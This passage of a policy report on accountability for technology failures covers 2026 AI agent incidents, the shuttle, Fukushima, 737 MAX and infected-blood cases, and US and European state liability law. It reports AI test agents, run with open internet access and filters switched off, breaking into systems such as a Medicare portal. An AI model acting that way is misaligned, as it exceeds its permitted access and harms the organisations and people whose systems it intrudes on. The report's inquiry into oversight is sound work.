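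The government formally told Parliament about the summer's incidents, including AISI's, in a written statement on 7 September (HCWS314). MPs can't ask follow-up questions about a written statement as they can when a minister speaks in the chamber. The same day, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that AISI had left his committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so there is no reason to think AISI was avoiding questions about its test. Still, AISI did not appear before the committee until 13 October, 11 weeks after the incident.

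On 4 September, Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan, the minister who answered for AISI. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she did not ask about AISI's own agents, although the incident had been public for a month.

### The attack on the DWP

The DWP pays Britain's pensions and benefits. On the evening of 26 November, some of its online services went down, including those for the state pension and universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The department announced the disruption the next day and later confirmed a cyber attack. Payments continued, but people could not make new claims online, and 600 extra staff had to answer phones.

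Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the attack on the DWP indicated the use of AI tools. He also said officials had followed "a well-rehearsed plan" in taking services offline, as LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported. The government has not identified the attacker or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that his assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

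Accountability also depends on how far the attackers' use of AI would excuse the people responsible for the systems. The National Cyber Security Centre said that recent attackers with AI tools had exploited weaknesses that were not new, and that the tools had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the DWP attackers also exploited such weaknesses, better maintenance might have stopped them. Nobody has said publicly how they got in, so it is too early to blame anyone.

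The National Audit Office had reported large gaps in the defences of critical government systems in January 2025, so ministers can hardly claim surprise. On 12 October, with the Medicare breach in mind, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone would breach Britain's defences, according to Eastern Eye. Ministers had also taken steps to reduce the risk. In the speech covered by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that AI tools had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two pilot schemes, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A useful question for the DWP is whether anyone had already recorded the weakness that let the attackers in.

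Burnham ordered an urgent investigation of the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons, and a review by the Cabinet Secretary of defences across government. The DWP is running the expert-led review, so much will depend on who the experts are and whether they publish. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, was due to brief Parliament, according to Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*.

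Ministers have offered only an amendment committing them to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's rules should cover government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. They have not promised to apply the bill's 24-hour reporting rule to those services.

### Did blaming the companies let governments off?

Having a company to blame did, to some extent, draw attention away from governments' own role. Kwon apologised in person 12 days after Australians learned of the breach, while a written account of the officials' part came out seven weeks later. In the United States, Clayton talked about what companies owed the government and said little about how well agencies protect themselves. Burnham had no company to blame for the DWP attack, and he answered questions about his government's defences within four days. This may be partly chance, since there are so few cases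 and the Liaison Committee happened to be meeting Burnham that Monday.

Governments can fairly reply that whoever runs an agent is best able to prevent it from doing harm. OpenAI decided to give its agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and only OpenAI could read the record of what the agent did. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It would be far more efficient for one company to restrain its agents than for 100 organisations to defend themselves separately. OpenAI later began monitoring its training runs in real time, which did not prevent another hack but helped the company tell New South Wales about it within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare hack.

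This is a strong argument for questioning the company first, but not for questioning only the company. Anyone who found the flaw in the Medicare portal could have used it, and a criminal would not have reported it to Services Australia. OpenAI was at fault for breaking in, but the agency may also have been at fault for leaving an old portal exposed and failing to notice an intruder for 12 weeks.

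The argument also applies to governments when they run the agents. Like OpenAI, AISI chose its agents' internet access, switched off the filters and held the transcripts. If that is why Kwon had to explain himself to a parliamentary committee, then AISI's directors should also explain themselves to MPs, and say who decided to leave the internet access open and when anyone last reconsidered it.

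## Who was held to account after past technological disasters?

Nobody died in the AI breaches of 2026, so older technologies provide better evidence of what happens to officials when a failure kills many people. NASA lost two space shuttles, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, and Britain's health service infected thousands of its patients. In each case an official inquiry established who had been warned and what they did about it.

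### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. Cold made the rubber harder and slower to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

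NASA had known of the danger for years. Since 1982 it had classed the joint as a part with no back-up, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, put a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who approved launches knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found. (Most people call it the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers.)

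On the evening before the launch, with the forecast well below freezing, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest flight so far. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. The managers then returned to the call and recommended launching.

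Their reasons had some merit. Soot had also leaked past a ring after a launch at 75°F, so the link with cold was uncertain, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. But Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, and that evening was trying to prove that they would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that Thiokol couldn't prove this, because most of the joints did hold. The delay Thiokol had suggested in a first call that afternoon was also fairly short, until noon or later the next day.

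The objection then went no higher, much like the memo about the water utility. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. At about 11.30 that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue had been resolved at his level and that a launch would break no rule. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and then dropped it. He didn't pass this on either, because he was not in Aldrich's reporting channel.

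The commission reported in June 1986, a little over four months after the accident. It concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the people deciding had known all the facts, that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". It was less critical of individuals. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it came closest to criticising them in its treatment of Mulloy and Reinartz. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, also records the managers' account that they had assessed the joints and had not thought them hazardous. If so, they made a serious error of judgment but did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. That would still not explain why Reinartz didn't let Aldrich judge for himself.

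No one faced criminal charges over the Challenger disaster. NASA moved Reinartz to a special projects office, and Hardy and Lucas retired. Mulloy lost his post, turned down a job in Washington and retired early at 52 on a reduced pension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rocket Manager Named in Wrongful Death Suit to Retire*. The pilot's widow had named him in a $15.1 million claim against NASA, but NASA officials doubted that he left because of it.

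Thiokol moved Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, two of the men who had rightly opposed the launch, to jobs without direct dealings with NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reported that McDonald, who had been Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that the company "just took my people away" and gave him more menial work. Rogers told a Thiokol executive that the two men should be promoted. The company denied having demoted anyone.

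The government and Thiokol paid four of the Challenger families a total of about $7.7 million, 40 per cent of it from the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Settlements Disclosed*. Thiokol also accepted a $10 million cut in its fees and gave up its profit on $409 million of repair work. In return it avoided a legal fight with NASA, and it remained the only supplier of the boosters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs*.

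NASA redesigned the joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and set up a safety office there. The commission had wanted that office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but the office never got it. NASA's space flight centres kept their own safety staff, who reported to the centre directors.

### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the launch decision and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She had expected to find managers who broke the rules to meet a schedule. She concluded that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that over several years those procedures had led them to accept a failing joint. She called this the normalization of deviance. It works roughly like this:

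1. A part behaves in a way that its design does not allow.
2. Engineers study the problem and decide that the shuttle can tolerate it.
3. The next flight returns safely, and everyone counts this as evidence that they were right.
4. Something slightly worse happens. It now looks like a small step beyond what the engineers have seen before, although it is a long way from the original design.

This process can happen without anyone making a reckless decision, which makes it hard to assign blame. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had described something similar: managers first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But Vaughan's account excuses some people more than others. The faulty joint had not become normal to Boisjoly, and Mulloy knew each time that he was waiving a constraint.

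The idea also applies beyond rockets. The AI Security Institute was slow to reconsider its test agents' open internet access, which looks like a small example of the same process.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle came back into the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. *Columbia* broke up over Texas and its seven astronauts died.

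The space shuttle's original design did not allow foam to fall off, but foam did so from the first flight onwards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. Large chunks came off the left bipod ramp on about one flight in ten, and in October 2002 a chunk from there damaged a booster.

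NASA's photographic experts recommended classing that strike as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged NASA to resolve it before the next launch or show that it was harmless. A meeting under Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, decided against this and instead asked the managers of the fuel tank to find the cause. The deadline for doing so slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

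At a review that October, the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, presented reasons for continuing to fly, including that no flight had yet suffered dangerous damage from foam and that the ramp's design had not changed. The second claim was untrue. NASA's safety office put the chance of the ramp keeping its foam at 99 per cent, but the board called this figure "sleight-of-hand" because the calculation left out several known losses. A long delay would also have disrupted the schedule for building the International Space Station.

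During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Linda Ham, a NASA veteran of 21 years, led the team responsible for not asking the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle. Without the pictures, the engineers still had to show that the wing was in danger. One of their slides mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests behind their computer model. Their 40-minute briefing had been reduced to a three-minute item by the time it reached Ham's team. Ham had looked up NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

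The *Columbia* accident board reported in August 2003, less than seven months after the accident. Its best-known conclusion is that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board found that habits from before the *Challenger* disaster had returned, including schedule pressure, safety staff who stayed quiet, and tolerance of parts that malfunctioned. The programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it. The board also blamed the White House and Congress, because the programme's purchasing power had fallen by 40 per cent in a decade while its ambitions had stayed much the same.

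The board insisted that individuals were still accountable for their actions, but warned that an agency that fixes the broken part and replaces the person who made the mistake will wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

Senators pressed NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, to name those responsible for the shuttle disaster. Sam Brownback asked how he could change a culture without changing the people, and Ernest Hollings said the Navy would have thrown out a captain in similar circumstances. O'Keefe refused to provide "a public execution". He said that 15 or so senior shuttle leaders had already been replaced and that the senators could draw their own conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Boss Rejects Call to Fix Blame for Shuttle*.

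Ham lost her post, as did Ralph Roe and Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle's engineering and integration offices. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Smelser had been reassigned and was due to retire. O'Keefe probably had good motives, because he needed frightened engineers to start speaking up. But his answer was incomplete as accountability, because Congress never heard what each manager had done wrong, and their successors could not tell which conduct had led to someone losing a job.

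The Columbia astronauts' families received $26.6 million from money Congress provided in 2004, according to CBS News' *NASA Paid Columbia Families Millions*. The board had asked for an independent engineering authority with its own budget and the sole power to waive technical standards, and NASA set one up. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank but missed the shuttle. This time NASA treated the foam loss as a serious warning and waited nearly a year before the next flight.

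### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's north-east coast, had four of its six reactors on ground 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011, after one of the strongest earthquakes ever measured, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site. The water knocked out the emergency generators and switchboards, so the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

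In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off the Fukushima coast, and put the chance at about 20 per cent within 30 years. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, to work out how such a tsunami would affect the plant. TEPCO resisted, and NISA let the matter drop.

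In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, asked a society of civil engineers to study the assumptions, which would take years, and ordered no sea wall or waterproof doors in the meantime. TEPCO told NISA, the nuclear regulator, about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

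NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. Ministry staff moved between regulating the industry and promoting it, and some senior officials later took jobs at power companies. Ordering expensive defences would have meant admitting that plants the ministry had long called safe were not. Seismologists also disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and the government's disaster council had declined to use it for planning.

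After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. It found that the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had colluded. It also concluded that NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

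The commission named few culprits. It attributed the accident more to how the organisations worked than to any one person's competence, and Kurokawa, in his foreword to the English version, blamed habits such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. He had a point, because TEPCO's managers chose in 2008 not to build defences and NISA officials chose in 2002 not to insist on a calculation, and other people in their posts could have decided differently.

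TEPCO's president had already resigned by August 2011, when the industry minister replaced three of the ministry's most senior officials, including the head of NISA. In September 2012 the government abolished NISA and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the industry ministry. The new regulator made operators meet much stricter rules before restarting their reactors.

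The courts took more than a decade:

- Public prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives. Panels of citizens, which can overrule prosecutors in Japan, forced a trial of Muto and two others for negligence over the deaths of more than 40 people, many of them patients who died after a chaotic hospital evacuation. Judges acquitted all three in 2019 and again on appeal in 2023. One of them, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.
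- In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion in a case brought by shareholders, among the largest awards ever made against individuals. An appeal court overturned it in June 2025.
- About 3,700 residents sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three judges to one, that the state was not liable.

The majority in the residents' case held that it made no difference whether officials should have foreseen a tsunami, and so did not decide the question. They reasoned that a sea wall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped the flood, because the real wave was much larger than forecast and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, replied that officials could also have required watertight doors and rooms, which might have kept the power on. The majority's test favours officials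 who do nothing, because nobody can observe how well a precaution they never ordered would have worked.

TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, largely from a state-supported fund. No NISA official ever stood trial.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed because Boeing had persuaded the regulator to leave it out of their manual.

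The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its work to employees of the companies it regulates. These employees inspect designs and sign documents on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 of them worked at Boeing, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and Congress had never given the FAA enough staff to check everything itself. But it also required Boeing engineers to report problems even though doing so went against their employer's interests.

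Some people at Boeing knew of a problem with MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and the FAA officials who dealt with pilot training did not learn of that change either.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. Few officials in any of these cases had such an explicit estimate of the danger. The agency had already reminded pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, apparently confident that the new version would arrive before another crash. China grounded the MAX within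 a day of the second crash, and the FAA grounded it after three days.

The House transport committee published its findings in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It blamed mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

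In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to Boeing employees, but the FAA must now approve each of them, and Boeing may not pressure them. Manufacturers must also disclose details of systems like MCAS. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, later admitted that the agency had been "too hands off".

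No FAA official appears to have lost a job over the crashes. Ali Bahrami, who was in charge of aviation safety during both, retired in 2021. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $60 million in pay and pension rights. Mark Forkner, a former Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

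Boeing itself admitted misleading the FAA and agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to the families. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025, at the Justice Department's request and over the objections of many relatives. In these prosecutions the FAA was the victim of a fraud. That was fair, because Boeing had withheld information, but it meant the courts had no reason to ask why the FAA was so easy to deceive or why it had acted so slowly on its own estimate.

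### Infected blood in Britain

Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, Britain's National Health Service gave more than 30,000 people blood or blood products infected with HIV or hepatitis. Most caught hepatitis C from transfusions. About 3,000 of those infected have died. People with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting, were at greatest risk because doctors treated them with concentrates made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Much of the plasma came from the United States, where companies paid donors, including prisoners and drug users. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders contracted HIV, including some 380 children.

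Doctors had known since the 1940s that blood could transmit hepatitis and that pooling many donations raised the risk. In 1975 the health minister David Owen promised that Britain would soon make enough of its own blood products, but the government never provided enough money to do it in time, and imports continued.

In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious diseases, wrote to the health department about AIDS. He recommended withdrawing haemophilia treatments, known as concentrates, that were made from American blood donated after 1978. An official thought this premature, and in July a committee of experts advised against a ban. It did so because the concentrates had changed the lives of people with haemophilia, who could bleed to death without treatment, because there was no easy way to replace all the American supplies, and because very few British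 patients had AIDS so far. But there were options between a ban and doing nothing, such as returning to older, safer treatments for children and mild cases, or telling patients about the risk.

British ministers told the public that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS. This was true for a while but misleading, because officials already thought transmission likely. Proof was also the wrong standard, as it had been at Thiokol. Britain began testing donated blood for hepatitis C in September 1991, more than a year after France, Japan and the United States.

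Victims of Britain's infected blood scandal campaigned for decades. Governments replied that patients had received the best treatment available at the time and that testing had started as soon as possible. Theresa May announced a full public inquiry in 2017. Its chair, the retired judge Brian Langstaff, reported in May 2024 that the disaster "was not an accident". He found that doctors, the blood services and successive governments had failed to put patients' safety first, and that many infections had been avoidable.

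Langstaff also found that the authorities had hidden much of the truth, though he did not think a few people had plotted to do it. Officials repeated reassuring lines that nobody had checked, and new ministers inherited them. This kind of concealment can last a very long time, because each official only has to repeat what the previous one said. In the 1990s someone in the health department also marked relevant files for destruction, and Langstaff concluded that this was deliberate.

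By 2024 most of the responsible ministers and officials had retired or died. No British official or doctor has been prosecuted over the infections, although France put three former ministers on trial over a similar scandal. Rishi Sunak apologised on behalf of the state on the day the report was published. The government set aside £11.8 billion for compensation that October and created a new authority to pay it. In July 2025 Langstaff published a further report, complaining that delays in the compensation scheme were themselves harming people. Fewer than 500 people had received their full compensation by then.

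### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Years to an official finding | Officials punished | Agencies reorganised | Victims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | 0.4 | None formally; several moved or retired early | NASA's shuttle management and safety office | $7.7 million to four families, partly by the contractor |
| *Columbia* | 0.6 | None formally; about 15 managers replaced | NASA's engineering oversight | $26.6 million, by the state |
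| Fukushima | 1.3 | Three senior officials replaced; none tried | Regulator abolished and replaced | More than ¥10 trillion, by TEPCO with state support |
| 737 MAX | 1.9 from the first crash | None known | FAA kept, with stricter rules on delegation | $500 million from Boeing, plus private settlements |
| Infected blood | 41 from Galbraith's letter | None | No regulator; a new body pays compensation | £11.8 billion set aside by the state |

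How long it takes to reach a finding has little to do with how many people died. Millions of people saw film of the shuttles breaking up, whereas patients with hepatitis died one at a time, in different hospitals, often years after they were infected. If an AI system shut down a city's hospitals, there would probably be an inquiry within months. An inquiry might take much longer to come if a system slowly made a benefits office or a hospital worse at its job.

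Officials who lost their posts left quietly, usually before or soon after the inquiry reported. Courts tried company staff after Fukushima and the 737 MAX but convicted none of them. Governments were more willing to reorganise an agency than to identify the officials who had failed, and NASA's experience after *Challenger* suggests that the effects of a reorganisation can fade within 15 years.

These cases were all selected because a disaster occurred, which limits what anyone can infer from them. In any large organisation someone is usually worried about something, so an inquiry after a catastrophe will nearly always find a neglected warning. To know how often such warnings deserve action, one would also need to count those that came to nothing and those that officials heeded. NASA several times grounded its shuttles, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts, but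 no commission has investigated whether those delays saved a crew.

For the same reason, the cases can't show that harsher punishment would have prevented anything. Hardly any of these officials had reason to fear prison, so there is no comparison group of officials who did. China's prosecutions after Tianjin don't settle the question either.

These cases show that the problem of many hands is often easier to solve than it looks. Investigators with access to the documents found that Reinartz hadn't told Aldrich, that Muto had asked for another study, and that Galbraith's letter had reached the department in 1983. It was usually clear who had known, but no one outside the organisation could ask them about it at the time.

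Comparison with the Tokai nuclear plant, further down the coast from Fukushima, somewhat weakens the charge of hindsight. Tokai's operator also received new, higher tsunami estimates in the years before 2011, and it raised the wall around the pumps that cooled the plant's emergency generators. The work was not quite finished on 11 March, and one of the three pumps flooded, but the other two kept running. The wave at Tokai was much smaller than at Fukushima, but it would have gone over the old wall.

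## Can the state or its officials be held liable for failing to act?

Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable for the Fukushima disaster because it doubted that a sea wall would have stopped the flood. An American court would probably have dismissed a similar case before reaching that question, because the law shields the federal government from suits over policy choices, however bad. European governments have a legal duty to protect life, and prosecutors in France and Italy have put ministers and scientific advisers on trial.

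### The discretionary function exception

Under the old doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody could sue the US government without its consent. People injured by a federal employee had to ask Congress for a private bill, and most of these bills failed. In 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act gave general consent. Victims of a federal employee's negligence can now sue the government if a private person who did the same thing would be liable under state law. Contino and Kuersten (2023) write in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that such suits are meant to compensate the injured and deter people from injuring others.

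The Act has 13 exceptions. The most important for AI risk covers any claim based on a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused that discretion.

The leading case on this exception arose from a disaster at Texas City, Texas. On 16 April 1947, a French ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire and exploded there. A second ship exploded the next day, and nearly 600 people died. The fertiliser came from old munitions plants that the Army had restarted to help feed Germany, Japan and Korea. In January 1947, after some of it caught fire in a railway wagon, a railway safety bureau had suggested bagging it at a lower temperature. Officers at two of the plants advised against this because cooling the fertiliser first would have greatly raised costs or cut production.

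*Dalehite v. United States* (1953) was a test case for some 300 claims totalling $200 million. The trial judge found that the government had been negligent in planning the fertiliser programme, making the fertiliser and policing the docks. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he was right about the facts but still ruled for the government, by four votes to three. "Where there is room for policy judgment and decision, there is discretion," the majority wrote. The exception for discretionary acts therefore covered the cabinet's decision to export fertiliser, the Army's choice of bagging temperature, and the subordinates who followed the Army's plan. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that this left the government liable only for minor wrongs.

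Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a suit over a tug that ran aground because a lighthouse had gone dark. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did, and sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep the light working.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the safety data the law required, and had released a batch that failed safety standards. The justices unanimously let the suit go ahead, because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific instruction.

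In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder in a failed savings bank sued over regulators' involvement in running it, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The Court held that even day-to-day management decisions can involve policy, and that judges should presume they do when the rules leave an official a choice.

Since then, courts have applied the test in two steps:

1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy specifically required a course of action and the official didn't take it, the exception does not apply.
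2. Was the choice of a kind that could rest on social, economic or political policy? If so, the government is immune, however careless the official was.

A victim who gets past both steps must still prove negligence, show that it caused the injury, and identify a rule of state law that would make a private person liable.

The word "could" in the second step greatly favours the government. A *Harvard Law Review* commentary, *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025), explains that nine federal appeals courts don't require the official to have actually weighed any policy. Sisk (2025), in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, objects that this lets government lawyers invent a policy reason afterwards. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997) proposed protecting only decisions in which an authorised official actually considered policy.

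The Supreme Court did not settle this question in a 2025 case about an FBI raid in Atlanta. A satellite navigation device had led agents to the wrong house, where they held a couple at gunpoint. The justices unanimously revived the family's suit but left the lower courts to decide whether finding the right house is a matter of policy.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Congress had told the commission to protect public health but left it to decide how. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on fallout.

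In *Allen v. United States* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah treated the case as partly about "who in fairness should bear the cost". The judge tried 24 sample claims and ruled for the victims in nine. He found that officials had not properly measured people's exposure or told them enough about the danger. Officials had also decided not to test milk because they did not want to worry the public.

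In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards. The victims couldn't point to any specific instruction that staff at the test site had disobeyed. They argued that the government could have made better safety plans, which the court thought was "probably correct" but not enough for liability. The general duty to protect health did not help them either, because turning it into a plan meant weighing safety against money, staff and national security. It also didn't matter whether officials had deliberately withheld a warning or had never thought of giving one.

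The director in the water utility example, who let a release date pass without deciding anything, would have the same protection as an official who spent a week weighing the evidence.

Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result with evident regret, writing that only Congress could help the victims. Congress did so in 1990. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act apologised on behalf of the nation and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers, and $100,000 to sick uranium miners. Downwind claimants had to show where they had lived and what illness they had, but not that fallout had caused it or that anyone had been negligent. The scheme had paid about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the downwind payment to $100,000.

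Congress had also paid the Texas City victims in 1955, though they got about $17 million of the $200 million claimed. Such schemes can compensate people who would never win in court. But Congress decides when to create them, sometimes decades late, and they pay victims without establishing which officials were at fault.

### A dangerous model and an agency that did nothing

Suppose the testing agency in the water utility example is federal, and its director reads the result and tells nobody. When criminals cut off the city's water, a hospital has to stop dialysis, and a patient dies. Her husband sues the government.

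If no binding rule specifies what the agency must do with such a result, the husband will almost certainly lose, because the director had a choice about whether to warn the utility. The government's lawyers can then suggest policy reasons for staying silent, such as protecting classified methods, keeping the company willing to hand over its next model, or not frightening people over an uncertain finding. The director need not have considered any of these reasons. The husband couldn't rely on Executive Order 14409, which creates no right enforceable against the government.

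From about 1950, Public Health Service doctors studied uranium miners and knew that radiation in the mines was dangerous. They agreed not to warn the miners so that the mine owners would let them in. The miners and their heirs sued and lost, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary of *Begay v. United States* (1985). An agency that tests AI models only with developers' consent has a similar reason to keep quiet, and a court could treat its silence as a policy decision too.

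Now suppose that Congress has passed a statute requiring the agency to act. The result depends on the wording.

| What the statute requires | Is the government still immune? |
|---|---|
| The agency must "promote the security" of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly, as in *Allen* |
| The agency must decide whether each model meets a safety standard, and it decides wrongly | Perhaps, if applying the standard involves policy and not just technical measurement |
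| The agency must decide this before a model's release, and it never does | No, as in *Berkovitz* |
| The agency must warn any utility at risk within 72 hours of a finding | No |

With a 72-hour rule, the exception no longer blocks the husband's claim, but he could still lose. Breaking a federal statute doesn't by itself make the government liable under the Act, so he needs a comparable duty in state law. In many states, a private laboratory could be liable if it undertook to warn utilities, they relied on it, and it carelessly failed to warn them. He must also show that the utility would have acted on the warning in time. The government would reply that criminals caused the death, and it could try to keep the test results out of court as state secrets.

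The test also gives the government's lawyers a reason to prefer vague rules. An agency becomes easier to sue if it binds itself to a strict rule about warnings, but remains immune if it promises only to take "appropriate" action.

### The duty to protect life in Europe

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the EU. Article 2 requires governments to refrain from killing people and to take reasonable steps to protect them from some dangers.

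The leading case on industrial hazards is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*. Families had built homes without permission beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991, experts reported to a Turkish court that methane could build up in the tip and explode, and that nobody had taken precautions. The authorities argued about who should fix it. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of rubbish killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

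The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in November 2004. Its reasoning can be set out as three questions:

- Did officials know, or ought they to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life?
- Did they have the power to do something that could reasonably have been expected to reduce it?
- Could they have done it without an impossible or disproportionate burden?

Officials knew of the danger because they had received the experts' report almost two years earlier. Even without the report, they should have known, since any competent inspection of the tip would have revealed the danger. A system to let the gas escape would have been affordable. The government argued that the homes were illegal, but officials had let the families stay for years and had even taxed them.

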